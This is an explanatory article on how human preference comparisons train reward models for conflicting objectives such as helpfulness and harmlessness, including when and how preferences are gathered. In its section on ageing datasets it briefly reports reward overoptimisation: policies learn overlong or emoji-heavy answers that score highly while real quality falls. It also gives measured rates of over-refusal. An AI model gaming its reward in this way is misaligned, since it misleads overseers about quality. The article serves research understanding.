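# Timing and consistency of human preference feedback when training reward models for conflicting objectives

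## How human comparisons become a reward model with several objectives

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for doing well. People pick the better of two outputs, over many pairs. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns from their choices to score any output. The AI system, called the policy, then learns to produce outputs with high scores.

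Most systems have more than one objective. A chatbot should be helpful and avoid harm, and people can judge each objective separately. The two are compatible on most requests but conflict on some. For example, the fullest answer to a question about making a poison is also the most dangerous one. A score that ranks every possible answer to such a question has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and that weighting comes, directly or indirectly, from people's judgments. It therefore depends on when people are asked and whether they would give the same judgment twice.

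### From comparisons to scores

The modern form of the method dates to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which the researchers trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. In each query, a contractor watched two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked which was better, that they were equally good, or that they could not be compared. This judgement is called a pairwise comparison. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a query. The researchers stored a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs that people could not compare. They chose comparisons over numerical ratings because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains and they were just as useful for learning. With a chatbot, people compare two responses to the same prompt.

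A comparison gives an order and no numbers. To get from one to the other, nearly everyone uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

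Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap in points between two players to estimate the chance of winning.

For text, developers usually start from a pre-trained language model and add an output that returns a single number. They then adjust its parameters to make the following loss as small as possible, where y⁺ is the response the person preferred and y⁻ the other one:

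loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

This is the cross-entropy loss. If the model gave one response a 73% chance of being chosen, the pair adds 0.31 to the sum when the person chose that response and 1.31 when they chose the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that minimising the loss is the same as finding the scores under which the observed choices were most likely.

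The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change its predictions. The size of those differences partly reflects how consistent people are. If annotators pick one response over another 95 times in 100, the fitted gap is about 3. It falls to about 1 if noisier annotators with the same underlying opinion pick that response only 73 times in 100. Some researchers separate the two effects by multiplying the difference in scores by a "rationality coefficient" β. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at large β the person almost always picks the response with the higher score. The plain formula sets β to 1. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. Under this assumption, the predicted chance of picking either response never exceeds 95%.

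Training the policy is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the predicted score in the place of a true reward. In the 2017 experiments three processes ran side by side: the policy acted, people compared clips of what it had done, and the reward model kept refitting to the growing set of answers. Language-model training usually subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which developers measure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' outputs. There is a mismatch in all this that Kaufmann and colleagues point out: the reward model learns to predict comparisons, but its use is to steer a policy, and a model good at the first job can still lead to a poor policy. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.)

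### One pooled model or one model per objective

The simplest way to handle two objectives is to train one reward model on all the comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this at the AI company Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one task, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In a separate task, they tried to provoke it into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, a fairly clear sign that the objectives conflict. A model trained on the mixture could judge both kinds, and its score served as the reward for the policy.

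The training data implicitly determines how much helpfulness a given amount of harm is worth, partly through the proportions of each kind of comparison. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were much less sensitive to these proportions. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) optimises the proportions on a dataset with five criteria, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and reaches a wide range of trade-offs by changing which criterion counts most.

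Pooling can also lose information. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's data, some on helpfulness alone, some on harmlessness alone and some on both. On a test of refusing dangerous requests, the harmless-only models made the right choice 96% of the time, the helpful-only models 0.2% and the pooled models 42%. On prompts that deserve an answer but that a cautious model tends to refuse, they made the right choice 6%, 91% and 64% of the time, respectively. Of the judgements that at least one of the two single-objective models got right, the pooled model also got 57% right on tests of helpfulness and 62% on tests of harmlessness.

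That is a strict measure, since a pooled model that exactly matched the better specialist could still score below 100%. The networks were also small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and the Anthropic result on size suggests that bigger ones would lose less. Tanwar and Atanasova also examined the mechanism. About half of the neurons that mattered most for one objective also mattered for the other, and switching off these shared neurons lowered the pooled model's score by 10 percentage points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. When they copied in the shared neurons' activity from each specialist in turn, the two specialists' activity tended to shift the pooled model's harmlessness results in opposite directions, but this pattern was almost absent for helpfulness.

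The alternative is to keep the objectives separate from the start. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators ranked the same two responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For a prompt asking how to become a serial killer, one response won on helpfulness because it was more complete and better organised, but lost on harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* kept both preferences, where a pooled dataset would record only one for that pair. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings trained a cost model. *LEMUR* (2026) also learns a reward model for each objective from separate streams of feedback, and updates those models while the policy is still learning.

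With K objectives the reward is now a list of K numbers, and *Beyond Compromise* (2026) writes a training target for each: the expected total of reward k, minus the KL penalty. Somebody still has to combine them. The usual way is a weight vector, a list of positive numbers w₁, …, w_K that sum to 1, where w_k is how much one unit of objective k counts:

combined score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

This weighted sum is called linear scalarisation. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) notes that a linear rule gives the same solutions whether the weights are applied to each individual reward or to the policy's final totals. The weights make the trade-off explicit, and a developer can change it without collecting new comparisons. Errors are also easier to trace. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu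 and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has broken a vase. With one overall score, its owner can learn only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451. With separate scores, the owner can learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point, and can then disagree with the estimate or the priorities.

A weight of one half on each objective makes them equally important only if their scores use comparable units, and fitting them separately does not guarantee that. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if annotators are less consistent about harm than about helpfulness, the fitted harmlessness scores are closer together, so harmlessness counts for less in the weighted sum unless someone rescales the scores.

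### Conflict, the Pareto front and a running example

Suppose a chatbot has three possible responses to a delicate question. Response A answers in full, B explains the general point but leaves out the risky details, and C declines politely. Their scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, on a common scale from 0 to 1, are A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.6, 0.6) and C (0.2, 0.9). A response's utility to a person, meaning how good that person considers it, is w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness, where w is the weight the person gives to helpfulness.

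| Response | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.2) | 0.41 | 0.55 | **0.69** |
| B (0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| C (0.2, 0.9) | **0.69** | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The cautious person gets C, the even-handed one gets B, and the one who cares most about help gets A. B wins only when w is between 3/7 and 4/7, or roughly 0.43 and 0.57. So if someone's true weight is 0.5 and a developer records 0.6, the system will pick A instead of B. At w = 0.5, B beats A by only 0.05, and under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 20, this person would still choose A over B about 27 times in 100.

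Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict here in that, among the best available responses, more of one means less of the other. One response Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of responses, or of whole policies, that nothing else dominates. A, B and C are all on it. A fourth response, D (0.5, 0.5), would not be, because B scores higher on both objectives and would therefore be a better choice than D under any weighting.

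How much two objectives conflict depends on the objectives and the task. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measured conflict by scoring responses from a model not yet optimised for either objective and counting how often two reward models ranked the same pair in the same order, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On dialogue, the reward models systematically disagreed, and improving one objective usually worsened the other. On summarisation, agreement was close to chance, meaning the scores were nearly unrelated. The Pareto front was short, and the choice of weights mattered little.

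Linear weights cannot select every point on a Pareto front. If B is removed, D joins the front because neither A nor C dominates it. But at w = 0.5, D scores 0.50 while A and C both score 0.55, and at any other weight D loses to one of them. Hayes and colleagues use "convex hull" for the part of the front that linear weights can reach. Allowing the system to choose at random removes this limitation, since a coin toss between A and C averages (0.55, 0.55), which is better than D on both objectives. But the average matters little to a person who gets one response, and Hayes and colleagues note that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. Some preferences also cannot be written as weighted sums. For example, a person who wants as much help as possible, provided harmlessness is at least 0.5, always prefers B when A, B and C are available.

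Weights can also cause problems during training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that adding up weighted losses may miss updates that would improve every objective at once.

### Before, during or after optimisation

Multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with such problems, sorts methods by the point at which people give their preferences. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Multi-Objective Optimization*, set out the usual division:

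- Before optimisation (a priori), the person must know the trade-off they want and state it accurately without having seen what is achievable.
- During optimisation (interactive), the person must look at the solutions found so far and keep adjusting their preferences, which Yu and colleagues call arduous and sometimes intractable.
- After optimisation (a posteriori), the person must choose from a set of finished solutions spread along the Pareto front, a set that becomes very expensive to produce as objectives multiply.

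In the example, asking before means settling on w before A, B and C exist. Asking during might mean showing the person A, hearing that it is too risky, and searching further towards C. Asking after means showing the person all three. Alignment research came late to this last option. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes HaM as the first a posteriori method for learning several objectives from human feedback.

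Hayes and colleagues criticise the a priori practice in reinforcement learning, where an engineer sets the weights, looks at the behaviour, and tries again. The relation between weights and results is often non-linear, so doubling the weight on power output may not double the power. They also object that this practice lets engineers make a decision that belongs to the people whose interests are at stake. Where preferences are unknown or likely to change, they recommend computing several policies and choosing among them later. When the comparisons are collected is a separate matter from when the trade-off is chosen. Bai and colleagues refreshed their comparisons roughly every week during training but never asked anyone to choose a weight.

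### What a single score assumes about people

Fitting a reward model usually starts by assuming that people's answers come from one true reward function that nobody can observe directly, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, Lambert traces the theoretical justification to a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms. The two that matter most here are completeness, which means the person can rank any two responses or call them equal, and transitivity, which means someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Transitivity is needed because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

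Training on stored comparisons also requires preferences to stay stable, because a comparison collected in March has to describe what the person wants when the policy trains in June. Lambert observes in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook, that reinforcement learning was developed around fixed rewards. Training also assumes that people choose according to a single score that combines everything they consider, such as tone, length, honesty and danger. Most projects assume this score is the same for every annotator, since they fit a single reward model to the whole group, but each of these assumptions can fail.

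## Preferences collected before optimisation

Before training, developers can either state a trade-off as a weight or a target, or collect comparisons once and infer the trade-off from them during training. The second approach is standard for language models. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most RLHF systems as offline, meaning that developers collect comparisons once, from models that do not change, and fit the reward model to that fixed dataset. Developers can also use both approaches, with a fixed dataset for each objective and a weight vector to combine the scores.

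### Weights, targets and exchange rates

Yu and colleagues list several ways besides weights to state a preference in advance. A person can name a target (or reference point), the level they hope to reach on each objective. They can say which objectives matter more without giving numbers. They can also give an exchange rate, which is how much improvement elsewhere would make up for losing one unit of some objective.

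The earlier responses score A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.6, 0.6) and C (0.2, 0.9), with helpfulness first and harmlessness second. If someone sets a target of 0.7 on both and the system minimises the largest shortfall, it picks B, which misses each target by 0.1, while A and C each miss one target by 0.5. Without B, the same rule would pick D (0.5, 0.5), which no linear weighting can select. An exchange rate is equivalent to a weight. Moving from B to A gains 0.3 of helpfulness and loses 0.4 of harmlessness, so A suits only a person who would give up more than 4/3 units of harmlessness for one unit of helpfulness, which corresponds to a weight on helpfulness above 4/7.

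The standard objection is that people have to choose these numbers before they know what is attainable. Yu and colleagues note that some people cannot state their preferences at all on very complex problems. Someone who thinks helpfulness matters slightly more may not expect a weight of 0.6 to select A, the most dangerous of the three responses. Targets have a similar problem. A target of (0.9, 0.9) is out of reach here, and a target of (0.5, 0.5) is so modest that a system could stop at D even though B is better on both objectives.

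Comparisons let people express preferences without assigning numbers, but the responses they compare usually come from the starting model. Annotators therefore judge the trade-offs in that model's responses, and training may produce responses with quite different trade-offs.

### The case for a fixed dataset

The main advantage is that annotators work once and the developer trains only one reward model and one policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) notes that refreshing the data periodically means retraining both models each time, which becomes burdensome as the updates become more frequent. Even one round of annotation is too much for some teams. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many newcomers skip human data and use AI feedback or an off-the-shelf reward model.

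A fixed dataset also makes experiments repeatable. Two teams can apply different training methods to the same preference pairs and attribute the difference in results to the methods.

Collecting preferences before optimisation also makes auditing easier, because anyone with the dataset can check it for conflicts. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) checked the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They found no pair with opposite labels in the two halves, and fewer than 1% of prompts in common. In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined the public dataset HelpSteer2. In 60% of its pairs, the winning response did not score higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

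### How a fixed dataset ages

A reward model is trained on the starting model's responses but then scores the responses of a policy that keeps changing. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to about 300 words and dislike anything beyond that, and the starting model writes between 50 and 200 words, so the longer answer wins every comparison. A reward model whose score rises linearly with length ranks all of these pairs correctly, but it also scores a 2,000-word answer above a 300-word one. The policy then learns to write 2,000-word answers. This is an example of overoptimisation, in which the predicted score keeps rising while real quality falls. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) notes that excessive length is a commonly reported form of it.

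More comparisons of the starting policy's responses do not solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the formal argument. With unlimited comparisons of these responses, training finds the parameters that best approximate people's true scores on them. The updated policy produces a different mix of responses, for which other parameters would fit better. Updates that rely on the old parameters are therefore generally biased, and training may never reach the best policy. Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification, where misspecification means that the reward model cannot represent people's true scores exactly. If it could, and the comparisons covered every kind of response, the shift would do no harm with unlimited data.

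When there are two objectives, their reward models may lose accuracy at different rates. Suppose training produces A′, a variant of A in an unfamiliar style, with the same true scores of 0.9 and 0.2. The harmlessness model was not trained on anything like A′ and scores it 0.5 instead of 0.2. At equal weights, A′ now gets 0.70 and B gets 0.60, so the policy learns to give A′, although its true utility is 0.55 and the person would prefer B. The trade-off has changed even though the developer kept the weights the same.

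*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured ageing with real annotators at Meta, on chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators judged which of two responses was more engaging. Meta collected these comparisons in dated batches and retrained its reward model after each batch on all the data so far. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each version of the reward model predicted correctly in existing conversations.

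| Reward model's latest data | 23 September 2024 batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model's accuracy dropped from 72.5% to 57.2% on a batch dated 25 days later, where guessing would score 50%. It did not get steadily worse after that. In live chats between annotators and the characters, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50.0% and 51.3%, no better than guessing.

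The bottom row shows that the December model still got 74.2% of the September comparisons right. If annotators had changed their minds about what is engaging, a model that fitted the new answers should have done worse on the old ones. The old answers apparently remained valid but covered too little of what the newer chatbots were writing. Nie and colleagues attribute the consistency of the judgements to annotation guidelines that they kept nearly constant. However, they did not isolate the effect of changes in the policy, and the batches may also have differed in their users, topics and annotators.

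The prompts used for reinforcement learning can also become outdated. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest chatbot and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test on real users, the first model did 10.6% better on depth of engagement and 1.6% better on breadth. But fresh data did not prevent every failure. A reward model trained on user conversations gave the twelfth version of the chatbot the higher score more than 70% of the time, yet users' engagement fell. That version used far more emojis, and the company responded by changing the annotation guidelines and the mix of data.

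Asghari and colleagues kept annotator preferences constant by simulating the annotators. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made all the choices. The policy was a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. One version trained on comparisons of the starting model's responses, and others received new comparisons as they improved. The best of these needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the result the fixed-data version reached with 200,000. That tenfold reduction overstates the benefit of new comparisons, because this version also chose the pairs about which its reward estimates were most uncertain. Versions that received new comparisons without choosing pairs this way still did much better than the fixed-data version.

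Wolf and colleagues also found that refreshing the data reduced overoptimisation, using much smaller models and a different simulated annotator. They got their best results by adding new comparisons to the old ones instead of discarding the old ones, which fits Meta's finding that old answers remain valid.

### Pairs on which the objectives disagree

When a response wins on one objective and loses on another, separate reward models can learn from both labels, as in *Safe RLHF*. DPO cannot do so directly, because each training pair has one chosen response, y⁺, and one rejected response, y⁻. Its loss is:

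loss = −average of log σ(r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻)), where r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of training. This β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to that copy and is unrelated to the rationality coefficient. The formula is the Bradley-Terry loss with r̂ in place of a reward model's score. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

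Some versions of DPO handle a second objective by adding its score difference to the formula. Xu and colleagues work out the effect on a single pair. The pair always pushes the policy in the same direction, towards y⁺ and away from y⁻, with a strength proportional to:

σ(r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺) + (w₂/w₁)[r₂(x, y⁺) − r₂(x, y⁻)])

In this formula, r̂ is the policy's implicit score for the first objective (now with β/w₁ in place of β), r₂ is a reward model's score for the second, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. When the policy does not yet favour either response and the weights are equal, the strength is 0.5 without the second objective, 0.73 if the chosen response scores 1 higher on that objective, and 0.27 if it scores 1 lower. So a pair on which the objectives disagree still trains the policy towards the response that is worse on the second objective, but less strongly.

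Xu and colleagues call a pair of responses reward-consistent if the chosen response scores higher on every objective. They prove that the second objective reinforces the update from a pair only when the pair is consistent. The proof covers the update from one pair, and does not guarantee that training on one prompt won't harm the model's behaviour on other prompts.

A further experiment tested the idea on a model already trained on harmlessness data. The model gave harmless answers to 90% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of openly harmful prompts, but won only 36% of helpfulness comparisons against the version from before that training. Further training on helpfulness data raised the win rate to 72% and cut the harmless rate to 57%. Using only the inconsistent pairs from that data gave a win rate of 74% and a harmless rate of 43%. Using only the consistent pairs kept the harmless rate at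 91%, but the win rate reached just 43%, possibly because few pairs were left.

To get more consistent pairs, Xu and colleagues generate new ones:

1. Sample eight new responses to each prompt and add the two original ones.
2. Score all ten with a reward model for each objective.
3. Discard every pair on which the objectives disagree.
4. From the rest, keep the pair with the largest gap on the objective being added. When training on all objectives at once, use the largest gap in the weighted sum.

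The resulting model was harmless on 84% of the AdvBench requests, 28 points more than with ordinary training, and won 71% of the helpfulness comparisons, about one point less. However, reward models selected the new pairs and AI models evaluated the results, so no person confirmed that the responses were better.

The filter also removes every comparison that reveals how someone weighs the objectives. If y⁺ scores higher on both, it has the higher weighted sum for any positive weights, so a cautious person and a person who cares mostly about helpfulness would both choose it. Their answers differ only on the discarded pairs. Among A, B, C and D, the filter keeps only B over D, because any two responses on the Pareto front each score higher than the other on some objective. Xu and colleagues give the example of whether siblings should be allowed to marry. One response explains the genetic risks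 and the law, and scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness. Another says only that it is not advisable, and scores 0.4 and 1.0. A person who prefers the first must put a weight of more than one third on helpfulness, but the method cannot use that answer.

In the version that trains on all objectives at once, the trade-off instead comes partly from the weights in the last step, which a developer sets in advance. When Xu and colleagues raised the weight on helpfulness from 0.2 to 0.8, the helpfulness win rate rose from 71% to 79% and the harmless rate fell from 97.5% to 94%. They also put some mildly inconsistent pairs back into the data for the model that had trained on harmlessness first. With 10% of such pairs, the win rate rose from 71% to 73% and the harmless rate fell from 84% to 82%. With 20%, the figures were 74% and 75%. AdvBench is a lenient test of what is lost by filtering,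 because its requests are openly harmful and a flat refusal is a good answer to them. The discarded comparisons matter most on delicate questions, where people disagree about how much to say.

### The order in which objectives are trained

Developers often have one dataset per objective and train on them in turn, which lets them add an objective without retraining from scratch. The order can affect the final trade-off even if nobody intended it to. Bhandari and colleagues tested this with two stages of DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using four datasets and both orders.

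The first measure is the margin, which is how much more the trained model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the original model did. It equals r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻), averaged over held-out pairs, with the original model as the reference. Zero means no change. The second measure is the percentage of pairs on which the trained model favoured the chosen response more than the original did, where 50% is neutral. The table shows how the second stage affected the objective trained first.

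| Dataset | Trained first, then second | Margin of first objective | Percentage of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0 → 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1 → 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1 → 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0 → 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
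| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3 → 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1 → 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instruction-following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4 → 84.1 |

On HH-RLHF, the model trained on harmlessness first lost 23.6% of its harmlessness margin after helpfulness training, while the model trained in the reverse order lost 68.8% of its helpfulness margin. The harmlessness-first model also finished with slightly higher margins on both objectives, at 0.707 against 0.609 for harmlessness and 0.283 against 0.228 for helpfulness. Each order was run with a single random seed.

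Individual pairs varied widely around these averages. In the run with the largest average loss, 39% of the helpfulness pairs improved on a related measure that adjusts for length. The largest losses were among the quarter of pairs on which the model had most strongly favoured the chosen response. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness training doubled the average helpfulness margin but lowered the percentage of pairs on which the model favoured the chosen response from 67.3 to 57.4, so large gains on some pairs must have outweighed losses on many others.

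Harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF rose after helpfulness training. Bhandari and colleagues emphasise that the harmlessness signal there is strong, since many of the pairs set a refusal against a clearly unsafe answer. But the two objectives also hardly conflict in that dataset. Training the original model on helpfulness alone raised its harmlessness margin to 1.318, whereas the same kind of training on HH-RLHF lowered the margin to −0.362, below its starting level. In all eight runs, the second stage changed the first objective's margin in the same direction as training the original model on the second dataset alone. The changes were often similar in size too. For example, harmlessness training on HH-RLHF lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.508 when it came first and by 0.503 when it came second. Much of what looks like forgetting may therefore be an ordinary side effect of the second dataset,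 which a developer could estimate by training on each dataset separately.

To look for a cause, Bhandari and colleagues compared the two objectives' gradients, the directions in which each would change the model's parameters. A cosine of −1 between the gradients would mean that improving one objective directly undoes the other. The average cosine for each run was between −0.007 and 0.028, so the gradients were nearly at right angles. The researchers conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause. They suggest gradual drift, an imbalance in signal strength, or the absence of the first dataset from the second stage.

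The evidence from gradient angles is weak, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They measured gradients only in the LoRA adapters they trained, which are small add-on matrices with about 84 million parameters, or 1% of the model. With that many dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and the effect of a small deviation can add up over hundreds of steps. The angles were also about 90 degrees on UltraFeedback, where both objectives improved a great deal, so the measure did not distinguish the runs that got worse from those that improved.

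Another limit is that Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed pairs of responses and did not test what the models wrote. A model can rank the safer of two given responses higher and still write a third that is unsafe. Xu and colleagues did test what their models wrote, on different data, and found the opposite asymmetry. Helpfulness training cut the harmless rate from 90% to 57%, while harmlessness training cut the helpfulness win rate from 77% to 62%. Each objective ended up higher when trained last than when trained first. Mixing the harmlessness data back into the helpfulness stage kept the harmless rate at 77% but lowered helpfulness by about nine points. With Xu and colleagues' reward-consistent pairs, the two orders finished within 1.3 points of each other on both objectives.

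## Asking for preferences during optimisation

Interactive methods question people while the policy is still learning, so a question can concern behaviour that did not exist when the project began. They repeat a loop:

1. Train the policy for a while on the current estimate of what people want.
2. Choose two examples of behaviour.
3. Ask a person which is better.
4. Update the estimate and return to step 1.

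Christiano and colleagues used this loop in 2017 with one reward model. With several objectives, the estimate may be a belief about the weight vector, a reward model for each objective, or both.

Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, argue for asking people for their preferences during optimisation, because they can then learn which trade-offs are possible and change their minds as the search goes on.

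### How MORAL learns the weights

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) extended the practice of asking for preferences during optimisation to deep reinforcement learning with learned rewards. Until then, researchers had mostly tried interactive multi-objective methods on bandits, where one choice doesn't change the situation for the next.

MORAL learns the objectives before collecting any preferences. Several experts each demonstrate how they would behave, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain each expert's demonstrations. A developer can add a hand-written reward for the main task. MORAL then asks preference questions to find the weights on these reward functions.

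The method starts with a prior, which is a probability for every possible weight vector before anyone has answered. Peschl and colleagues gave equal probability to all vectors with no negative entries and a length of at most 1. Each answer then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × P(answer 1 | w) × … × P(answer n | w)

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of each answer. After every update, the policy trains until the next question on the average weight vector under the new probabilities. If all the reward functions come from demonstrations, the best policy for a given weight vector w has the smallest weighted average KL divergence from the behaviour that each reward function implies. The weights therefore determine how closely the policy follows each expert.

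The scale of the rewards has the same effect as the rationality coefficient β. If one reward function produced very large numbers, a single answer could rule out most of the possible weights. MORAL therefore divides each reward function by the total reward earned by a policy that imitates the corresponding expert.

### Two answers in the running example

In the running example, the responses score A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.6, 0.6) and C (0.2, 0.9), with helpfulness first. Suppose a person prefers B to both A and C. If people never made errors, preferring B to A would mean that w, the weight on helpfulness, is below 4/7, and preferring B to C would mean that w is above 3/7. These two answers would then be enough to show that B is the right response.

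People do make errors, so suppose instead that they follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 10, and that w is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. At w = 0.3, B's utility is 0.19 above A's and 0.09 below C's. The probability of "B over A" is σ(1.9) = 0.87, the probability of "B over C" is σ(−0.9) = 0.29, and the probability of both answers is 0.25. At w = 0.5, B's utility is 0.05 above both A's and C's, so the probability of both answers is 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.39. At w = 0.7, it is 0.25 again. Dividing these three probabilities by their sum, 0.89, gives the last column of the table.

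| Weight on helpfulness | Before any answer | After "B over A" | After "B over C" as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The true weight is still more likely to be 0.3 or 0.7 than 0.5. If the person gave the same two answers seven times each, and each answer counted as independent evidence, the probability of 0.5 would rise to 91%. But the average weight is already 0.5 after two answers, so a system that trains on the average would aim for B. Such a system can reach the right policy long before it has good evidence about the weight.

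### Choosing which pair to show

MORAL chooses the pair whose answer should rule out the most weights, whichever way the person answers. It gives each pair this score, where the averages run over the current probabilities of w:

score = min(average of 1 − P(y₁ preferred | w), average of 1 − P(y₂ preferred | w))

The two averages add up to 1, so the score cannot exceed 0.5. A pair scores poorly if the system can already predict the answer. The next table gives the scores in the running example.

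| Pair | Before any answer | After "B over A" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| B and C | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The rule would begin with A and C, the two extremes. If the person had instead started with A and B and chosen B, the rule would pick B and C next. The formula is also flawed because it gives two identical responses a full 0.5. The person is equally likely to choose either one at every weight, but their answer carries no information.

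Checking every possible pair would take far too long in a realistic task. MORAL instead samples random pairs from the policy's behaviour as it trains and asks next about the pair with the highest score. Peschl and colleagues compared this with asking about random pairs, using simulated answers in a delivery task. More questions brought the policy closer to the desired trade-off under MORAL's rule, but with random pairs, 50 questions gave a worse match than 25.

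Li and Guo (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, have the person compare two whole policies. They choose the two with the highest values of:

I(π) = μ(π) + α√(σ(π) × n / n_π)

Here μ(π) is the predicted utility of policy π, and σ(π) is the variance of that prediction, not the logistic function. n is the number of questions asked so far, and n_π is the number that involved π. α sets how much to favour policies about which little is known. For example, if α = 0.5, σ = 0.04 and n = 4, a policy that has appeared once gets a bonus of 0.2, and one that has appeared four times gets 0.1. The rule also favours policies with high predicted utility, while MORAL's rule depends only on how much the answer would reveal about the weights.

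Many interactive methods come from evolutionary optimisation, which improves a population of solutions by repeated selection and variation. In *Direct Preference-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization with Dueling Bandits*, Huang, Wang and Li (2025) group the population into clusters with similar scores, because comparing over 100 solutions individually would take too many questions. Their algorithm picks two clusters, the one most likely to contain the person's favourite and a rival that might beat it, then shows the person one random solution from each. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Astudillo and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of Thompson sampling, which draws a random guess from the current belief and acts as if it were true. This method outperformed several alternatives on test functions and on simulated exoskeleton and driving tasks.

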